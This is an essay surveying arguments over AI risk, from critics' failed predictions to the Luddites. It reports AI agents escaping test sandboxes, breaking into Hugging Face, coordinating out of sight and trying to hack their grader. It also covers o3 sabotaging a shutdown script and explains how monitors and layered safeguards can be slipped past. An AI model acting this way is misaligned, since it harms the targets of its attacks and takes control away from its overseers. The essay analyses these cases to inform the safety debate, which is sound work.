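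As evidence, LeCun said in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training. He added that no car has reached "level five", the ability to drive itself anywhere in any conditions, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. According to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, he contrasted these failures with AI's success at proving theorems and passing professional exams.

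LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain around two million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. He said a large model's training text contains about as much, but would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. However, most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn how objects behave.

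*From Tokens to States* (2026) disputes the second step of LeCun's argument. A language model takes in and puts out words, but it may represent the state of the world internally. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's choice of legal moves changed to match. The paper adds that a model can plan further ahead by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

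Ng also found Othello-GPT compelling. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes him as saying that language models understand the world "to some extent".

The experiment shows that a program can acquire a world model by predicting a sequence of symbols, but not that it can acquire a good enough model of a kitchen. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, and the rules never change. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) sides with LeCun and says that purely language-based models have only marginally improved robotics, self-driving cars and surgical decisions.

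Even if LeCun is right about kitchens, his argument shows only that present methods fall short. In a paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence, LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues recommend world models as a way for machines to plan and to take on new tasks without practice. If LeCun's company succeeds, superintelligence will be closer. He also concedes that language models are good at programming and mathematics, the skills AI research mostly needs.

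Marcus thinks language models lack reliable abstraction. Someone who has learned the rule for addition can apply it to numbers they have never seen. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks instead learn patterns that hold near their training examples and fail further away. In June 2025 he promoted a study in which Apple researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but almost always failed by about ten discs, even when the researchers told them the method.

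A model that has grasped the rule can still collapse in this way. Eight discs take 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will finish without a mistake only 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 77% of the time. Most people would also make a mistake in 255 moves. The models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs, which is better evidence of abstraction than a list of moves. But Marcus is right that nobody should trust a machine with a long task if it makes mistakes like these and doesn't detect them.

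Newport wrote in September 2026 that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all, and that simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He didn't list the innovations, so his claim is hard to test, and even if we knew how many were missing, we wouldn't know how many years they would take. He also pointed out that much of AI has little to do with language models, including the systems that play games, predict protein structures and drive cars. This is a good reason not to judge all of AI by chatbots, but it also means that AI could keep advancing even if language models stall.

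### The record of predicted barriers

Critics have been naming things that language models can't do for long enough that many of their claims can be checked.

| Barrier | Who named it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what "it" refers to when this takes common sense | Hector Levesque, 2011 | A model passed 90% accuracy in 2019 |
| Adding one trophy to two | Marcus, 2020 | GPT-4 did it in 2023 |
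| Scoring 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems by scaling alone | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | A Google model scored 50% in 2022, partly through new methods |
| Knowing that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | LeCun, 2022 | GPT-4 knew it in 2023 |
| Growing out of silly mistakes | Pinker, 2022 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 stopped making many of them |
| Inferring that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon | Pinker, 2023 | Later models did it |
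| Writing full proofs for olympiad problems | Marcus and Ernest Davis, April 2025 | Two companies' models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| Doing what a ten-year-old can do around the house | LeCun, 2026 | Still stands |
| Driving anywhere in any conditions | LeCun, 2026 | Still stands |

LeCun chose the table example because he thought it too obvious for anyone to have written down, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Hendrycks and his colleagues extrapolated from 2021 models that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A year later, a Google model with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters passed 50%.

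The list probably makes the critics look worse than they are, because people remember the predictions that failed. Alexander, who was trying to win an argument, supplied the trophies and both of Pinker's entries in his October letter. In 2023 Pinker also said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander answered with a chart of progress since then, but whether progress is exponential depends on what the chart measures.

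A machine can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Levesque designed a test made up of sentences that were meant to be immune to statistical tricks. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" is. When models got such sentences right, Marcus and his co-authors declared the test defeated but denied that the machines had acquired common sense. That was a fair reading of the models of the time, but the same argument gets harder to accept as models pass more kinds of test.

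One of the critics' claims, Marcus and Newport's view that larger language models won't be enough, has held up. Besides enlarging the models, developers got them to write out their reasoning, rewarded them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and gave them tools. So the earlier models did lack something, but developers added it within a few years and kept the language model at the centre of the system.

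### Mathematics in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that prime numbers become sparser, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this pattern to what is now called the zeta function. He conjectured that the places where the function equals zero, apart from some that are easy to describe, all lie on a single line. If they do, a known formula very closely approximates the number of primes below any given size.

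Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the six months before the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

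On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs had accepted every step.

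Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

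Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude for months, and that the two had relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years and that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the true length is 60,000 pages.

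Marcus is right that Alpöge played a large part. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but also that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The October results suggest that models often need much less guidance on easier problems.

The point about Lean is stronger. Lean checks each step immediately, so a system can try many steps and keep the valid ones. Without such a check, a proof this long would be hopeless. If each of 17 million lines had one chance in a million of containing an uncaught mistake, the chance that the whole proof contained none would be about one in 24 million. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic tools like Lean, and here he seems to have been right. But developers can then use existing software to make up for unreliable abstraction, so it is less of a barrier than he suggests, at least in mathematics.

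Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Hacking can be tested too, because an attack either works or doesn't. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such an AI would disappoint many customers but could still be dangerous.

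### Forecasts that came too early

People who expected rapid progress have a poor record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

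It is too soon to add *AI 2027* to this list. When Alexander and his co-authors published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. But someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades also considers it the most likely year, while expecting AGI to come later. So even if 2027 ends without AGI and the story turns out to be wrong, the probabilities behind it may not have been wrong.

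Machines eventually did most of what Simon predicted, but later than he said. The critics in the table were wrong about whether machines could do these things at all, or at least about how much would have to change first, so neither side's record shows that it can forecast well.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The problem could wait until people lived there.

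Russell gave two answers. First, a distant danger can still require immediate work. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. Second, he thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was wrong, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, but companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

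The asteroid analogy shows that distance alone doesn't justify waiting. But nobody can calculate whether or when superintelligence will arrive, as astronomers can for an asteroid. The settler analogy is a better answer to Ng, because the settlers are causing their own problem on purpose and could work on the air supply before they leave.

LeCun still makes a version of Ng's argument. According to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superpowered machine could suddenly appear and take over. He is probably right about today's AI, but the people who worry are mostly thinking of later machines. Gradual progress would help if people could tell from it how much time was left. But in July 2026, after AI had already resolved the unit distance conjecture,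 forecasters still expected to wait more than a decade for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came four months later.

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, objects to a proposed treaty against superintelligence. The subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", but governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, and agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons that no army had used in battle. Kaplan's better argument is that no clear test separates a superintelligence from the systems already on sale, so nobody could say what the treaty covers. He prefers regulating harms as they emerge, which works when harms start small and people can repair them, as with most car accidents, but wouldn't work for an irreversible loss of control.

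### When to start

To make Russell's point about lead time exact, let *T* be the number of years until superintelligence arrives and *S* the number needed to learn how to control it. If people knew both numbers, they would have to start work by the time *T* had shrunk to *S*. If deflecting the asteroid took 25 years, they could safely wait until 2044.

Nobody knows either number for superintelligence, and the uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that *T* has a 25% chance of being 8 years, a 25% chance of being 20 years and a 50% chance of being 40 years, and that *S*, whatever the value of *T*, has a 50% chance of being 5 years, a 30% chance of being 15 years and a 20% chance of being 30 years. *T* then averages 27 years and *S* averages 13, so someone who looked only at the averages would wait 14 years before starting.

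| Years before work starts | Chance that the solution comes too late |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 37.5% |
| 14 | 47.5% |

If work starts now, it will finish too late if superintelligence arrives in 8 years and the solution takes 15 or 30 (25% × 50%), or if superintelligence arrives in 20 years and the solution takes 30 (25% × 20%). The total chance of being late is 17.5%, so someone who would accept only a 10% chance should have started already. Waiting 14 years would be safe if both averages were certain to be right, but given the uncertainty, it fails almost half the time. The rule is therefore to start while the chance that *S* exceeds the time left is still acceptable.

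Not knowing when superintelligence will come is therefore a poor reason to wait. In this example, there is an even chance that it is 40 years away, but most of the danger comes from the chance that it arrives much sooner.

Ng could reply that early work may be wasted. This was a serious objection in 2015, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like and researchers who prepared for the wrong kind of machine might have had to start again. It is weaker now that they can test safety methods on capable models, though a new design such as LeCun's might still make some of that work obsolete. Wasted research would cost a few thousand salaries at most, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe. AI might also shorten *S* by helping with safety research, but people would need a way to tell whether its help was sound.

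### What a fallen barrier shows about the next one

To argue that the danger is distant, a critic needs a barrier that will last longer than the safety work takes. The record gives some guidance about how likely that is. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that language models will meet a permanent barrier somewhere in the next ten steps of difficulty, with each step equally likely to be the one. Then the models pass the first seven. The chance that a barrier lies in the last three is now

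(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

The chance that a barrier exists has fallen from 50%, so the failed predictions are some evidence against one. But the chance that the barrier is at the very next step has risen from 5% to about 8%, because there are fewer places left for it to be. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the eighth prediction must be wrong because the first seven were.

The failures do count heavily against one way of finding barriers, which is to assume that future models will get wrong whatever the best current model gets wrong. A critic who can explain why a limit should persist deserves more attention. LeCun offers such an explanation for physical tasks, and Marcus for fields where nothing can check the machine's work.

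Some limits remain. At Google DeepMind, most code changes still needed a person's help in October. Mathematicians haven't settled whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on betting markets. He thinks the traders overreacted. They may have made the opposite mistake to the critics', by assuming that the next famous problem would soon be solved because one had been.

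The danger is distant only if the barrier also blocks the abilities that would make a machine dangerous. It may be decades before a robot can tidy a house as well as a ten-year-old, but breaking into a computer network doesn't require physical skill.

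## The argument that a superintelligence would be harmless

Some critics accept that people may build a superintelligence, perhaps soon, but deny that it would be dangerous. They dispute the third premise of the case for risk, that the machine's goals may differ from people's, or the fourth, that people might be unable to correct it.

Russell gave one of the first systematic replies in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the source of his catalogue of denials. He thought some of them hardly worth refuting. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. He spent more time on the claim that a machine would have no motive to harm anyone.

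### Where a machine would get its motives

Pinker thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He and LeCun argue roughly as follows.

1. People want power and survival because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted them.
2. Engineers, not natural selection, produce AI systems.
3. So a machine won't want these things unless an engineer builds the desire in.
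4. Engineers have no reason to do that.

The first two steps are mostly right. Even among people, intelligence often comes without ambition, as with the many brilliant mathematicians who have no wish to run a country.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument by separating two things that people call goals. He accepts that an AI can pursue a complex objective for a long time and that this brings new risks. But he argues that the AI has no stake in its own survival, whereas evolved creatures carry their goals from one situation to the next and resist anyone who interferes.

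Russell answers that survival is an instrumental goal, so nobody has to build it in. A driver on the way to a wedding wants petrol without having an instinct for it. Similarly, a machine doesn't need to fear death to avoid it, since "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

### The off switch

Russell thought the most common reply among AI researchers was "we can always just switch it off". He compared this to saying that anyone can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, since a superintelligent machine would have thought of the switch too.

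To see why a machine would avoid being switched off, suppose it gets 100 points for finishing a job and none otherwise. It estimates a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can disable the switch, but it would lose 1 point for doing so.

1. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 95 points.
2. If it disables the switch, it can expect 99.
3. It chooses whatever gives the higher expected score, so it disables the switch.

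The machine makes the same choice whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 1%. Greater intelligence makes this worse, because the machine will find easier ways to disable the switch. It would also have a reason to hide what it was doing, since people who noticed would try to stop it sooner.

A designer could deduct 10 points for disabling the switch, which would lower that option's score to 89. But the machine might copy itself to another computer or talk the operator out of pressing the button, and the designer would have to anticipate every such workaround.

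The argument assumes that the machine pursues only a fixed objective and plans far enough ahead to take its off switch into account. Russell calls the pursuit of a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI and wants engineers to abandon it. In 2017 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues analysed a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it tells her the plan and leaves the switch working, she will stop it only in the bad case, so the expected value is 7. This gives the machine a reason to let her keep control. The reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows what she wants, or if she presses the switch by mistake too often.

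Whether a machine would resist shutdown depends on how people build it. LeCun's proposal, a machine that plans with a world model, is closer to Russell's standard model than language models are. In his 2022 description, the machine picks the action that it predicts will best meet its objective, part of which its designers fix. He wants the designers to include guardrails in that objective. This might work, but they would face the same difficulty of anticipating every harmful way the machine could meet the objective.

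### Whether today's models have goals

Developers of language models don't write down an objective such as "finish the job". Training may produce a collection of habits rather than a single goal.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists goal-directedness among the assumptions that the argument for risk depends on. She also gives reasons to expect goal-directed systems. They are useful, so companies will pay for them, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it.

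Companies now sell such systems as agents. Newport describes how they work in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*. A program sends a language model a goal and a description of the situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, updates the description and repeats. The goal can stay fixed for the whole run even if the model has no goal of its own. Newport adds that most agents are harmless, and that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

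Researchers have also tested whether models resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, which suggests confusion rather than a wish to survive. But Palisade later reported sabotage by several other models whose instructions explicitly forbade it. Russell's argument requires only that a model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

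### The attack on Hugging Face

By early September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) had counted three major incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments where developers were running them. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

While testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them a research model for internal use only, OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

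Kaplan wrote about the attack in Persuasion the day after the news broke. He pointed out that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and asked for advanced hacking. Once free, the AI finished its task and reported the results; it did not "fly like a bird and live large." He took this as evidence that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He calls anything a machine does that its users didn't intend a bug.

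In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He stressed that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The attack did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, though Amodei admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

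These readings conflict less than they seem to. Kaplan is right that nothing suggests the agents wanted freedom or hated people. But Russell's argument requires only that a machine pursue its task by means its owners would have forbidden, and OpenAI's agents did that. Calling this behavior a bug doesn't make it less dangerous, because the third premise is about this kind of bug.

The self-sacrifice Amodei describes supports Pinker and LeCun in one respect, since creatures with a survival instinct rarely sacrifice themselves so easily. It also fits Russell's account, in which an AI has reason to stay switched on only when that helps it achieve its objective. One agent out of several hundred can shut down with very little effect on the objective if the others finish the job.

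The attack most weakens the claim that engineers have no reason to build dangerous drives into an AI. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been training a model to be highly persistent, so that it would keep working on problems that seem impossible, such as old mathematical conjectures. OpenAI warned in its own report that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment". Customers want an assistant that doesn't give up when it meets an obstacle. Some obstacles are rules, and a persistent assistant may try to get around them even if nobody gave it a desire for power.

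A third reading is that management is to blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that the word "rogue" hides the decisions of the people who designed the tests. They list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. OpenAI is surely responsible for its agents, but it doesn't follow that a more careful company could control much more capable ones.

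Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann in October that the idea of machines rising up to eliminate humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he said agents are different.

### Knowing and caring

The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them.

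Russell grants that the machine might understand a harm perfectly well, but argues that understanding a harm is different from caring about it. A con artist has to know what his victims hope for and fear, and he uses that knowledge to rob them. If people leave something they value out of a machine's objective, the machine may know that it is destroying that thing and have no reason to stop.

The idea that intelligence leads to the right goals by itself conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which can take any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. He credits David Hume with refuting the idea that intelligence is enough. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition would disagree, because they think a fully rational agent would see a reason to respect others.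 Even if they are right, nobody knows whether training would produce that kind of rationality.

The records of the July attack give some evidence. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that draws on METR's investigation, covers 1,206 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent considers whether to join the attack or cheat in other ways. Three quotations show agents considering whether to warn people, but METR found no sign that any of them tried. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour, and twenty transcripts are a small share of the total. Still, the agents in these cases recognised a possible wrong and apparently didn't warn anyone.

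Brooks does have a good argument against one old story, in which a machine told to make paper clips converts the whole planet into them because it takes the order literally. A machine that can outwit people would know they didn't mean that. Language models usually grasp what people mean, so developers can reward a model for doing what they meant without having to define it first. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a clever machine with terrible goals is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. But developers still have to make the model act on what it understands. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during testing, even though they could probably have said, if asked, that the testers didn't want this.

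### The culture of safety

Pinker has also argued that "the culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with the serious risks of AI. Some history supports him, since engineers have made aircraft, cars and factories far safer than they were a century ago.

Russell answers that the same advanced societies produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He also thinks Pinker misunderstands the culture of safety, which consists of people who point out how things could fail and then find ways to prevent it. The culture is no reason to stop pointing out possible failures, just as good health is no reason for a patient to stop taking the medicine that maintains it. Pinker could reply that he objects only to far-fetched warnings, but then he needs an argument other than the culture of safety to show that these warnings are far-fetched.

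Safety cultures also learn largely from accidents, as airlines do when investigators find the cause of a crash. Learning this way, like Kaplan's plan to regulate harms as they emerge, fails when nobody can undo the accident.

The attack on Hugging Face was a useful accident because it did little damage and was public. Afterwards, OpenAI promised stronger barriers and closer monitoring. But OpenAI's report also describes earlier incidents, in which agents communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. A company with a strong safety culture might have acted on those incidents before the break-in.

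### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against alarm about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they don't mean harmless or unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

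They think that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People gain power by using tools, so a fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, not people working alone. For this reason they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

They also expect AI to change the economy over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to use it are separate stages, each with its own delays. A review in the journal Jotwell gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

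Finally, they see many ways to control a machine besides giving it good values. Companies can monitor it, audit it, build in automatic cut-offs and grant it only the permissions it needs. They expect this work to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

The comparison with people who use AI is fair today, but it becomes less reassuring as the people contribute less. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one. Checking an hour's work would take about 167 hours. If an automatic monitor flags only the most suspicious 1% for review, the checking takes 100 minutes, which two people can manage. But their control then depends on the monitor flagging the actions that matter.

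Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two arguments are separate. They agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and proposed countering them with resilience, meaning better defences throughout society. They doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI in a few hands, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months.

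Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is sound. Electricity also spread slowly, but AI systems, unlike power stations, can look for ways around their operators' instructions.

Some optimists expect AI systems to keep one another in check. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than one machine that rules the world, and Kaplan says that the protection against malevolent AI is benevolent AI. Competition limits what any one company can do, but it protects people only if some of the competitors are reliably on their side, which is the point in dispute. AI systems may also cooperate with one another, as hundreds of agents at OpenAI did without being asked.

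It is hard to say what would refute a view as broad as Narayanan and Kapoor's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it a worldview and tell readers not to adopt it merely because one new model disappointed them. But according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

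The events of 2026 did change some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. The first admission matters most, because a model that OpenAI had never released carried out much of the July attack, and slow adoption gave no protection against it.

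They still think control is a better investment than alignment, the attempt to give AI the right goals. In their view, known methods would have prevented the attack, but more capable agents will need better methods. That is closer to their critics' position than the 2025 claim that no breakthroughs were necessary.

OpenAI's report recommends using independent safeguards. If each of three such safeguards stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past them all. But if 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the agents share what they learn, one success may allow all of them to get past the safeguards.

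Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from the fact that the agents were "incompetent at hiding their traces" and came to public attention long before they could do serious harm. This is good evidence that some warnings arrive early, but weaker evidence that all of them will, because the public hears only about agents that somebody caught.

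## The charge that safety advocates are Luddites

A person needs no answer to the case for risk to say that people have always feared new machines and that the machines turned out fine. People with such fears are usually called Luddites, but the original Luddites knew their machines well, and most of them did not oppose machinery in general.

### The machine breakers

The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, among knitters who made stockings on hand-operated frames. The knitters used these frames every day, and the machine had been around since William Lee invented it in 1589. They objected to some employers who cut wages, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and sold cheap stockings sewn together from pieces cut out of wide sheets of knitted cloth. Bands of men broke these employers' frames at night, and often spared the frames next door. They signed their letters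 as Ned Ludd, who probably never existed.

In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They rightly expected a new machine, the shearing frame, to take their work. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites an 1817 count of 3,378 croppers, in which more than a third had no work and most of the others had too little. In Lancashire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms.

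Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and workers scattered over many villages could not easily strike, so they put pressure on employers by damaging their property. E. P. Thompson lists the Luddites' demands, which included a legal minimum wage, arbitration of disputes and new work for skilled men whom machines had displaced. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant compares the factory owners to today's technology companies and draws attention to a letter that demanded an end only to "Machinery hurtful to Commonality".

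Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. A court in York had 17 men hanged in January 1813.

The name survived mostly as an insult. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the Industrial Revolution. Thompson wanted to rescue the original Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity", but he had little effect on everyday speech. Maynard (2023), in *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?*, notes that people now use the word for someone who can't work out how to send emojis or refuses to use a payment app. Some people have claimed the name for themselves, including the psychologist Chellis Glendinning, who published notes towards a "Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990.

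Russell quotes Etzioni's account of weavers "throwing their shoes in the mechanical looms". This seems to be a legend. It comes from a popular explanation of the word "sabotage", which does derive from *sabot*, the French for a wooden shoe. But the French verb *saboter* meant to clatter about or to botch a job, and French trade unionists didn't adopt "sabotage" for deliberately bad work until the 1890s. The Yorkshire Luddites used sledgehammers, which they called Enoch after Enoch Taylor, a blacksmith whose firm made both the hammers and the shearing frames they broke.

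Etzioni said that people reacted as they did because they didn't know what a new technology would do to their livelihoods. This is even less accurate than his remark about shoes, because the croppers knew exactly what it would do.

### The Luddite Award

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Atkinson's think tank, held a panel in Washington on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists five panellists: Russell, Atkinson, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the computer scientist Manuela Veloso, and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Russell and Tegmark later wrote that Atkinson had chaired the event, but according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Daniel Castro, a vice-president of the think tank, opened it.

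Atkinson said AI would cure diseases and alleviate poverty, and that governments should double or triple research on it. According to InsideSources, he scolded the others for statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism.

Nobody on the panel had opposed AI research. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said. He complained that the field spent billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable and very little on making them do what people want. He added that even a 5% chance of wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal". He also admitted that press coverage was often sensational, saying that articles he appeared in almost always included two pictures of the Terminator.

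Atkinson and Russell agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. By ITIF's own account, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening. CIO's *The Terminator question* reports that Russell wanted research to continue but to be able to halt it before things got out of hand, and that Atkinson agreed people should give up a benefit if the risk was too high. They disagreed mainly about whether to say such things in public.

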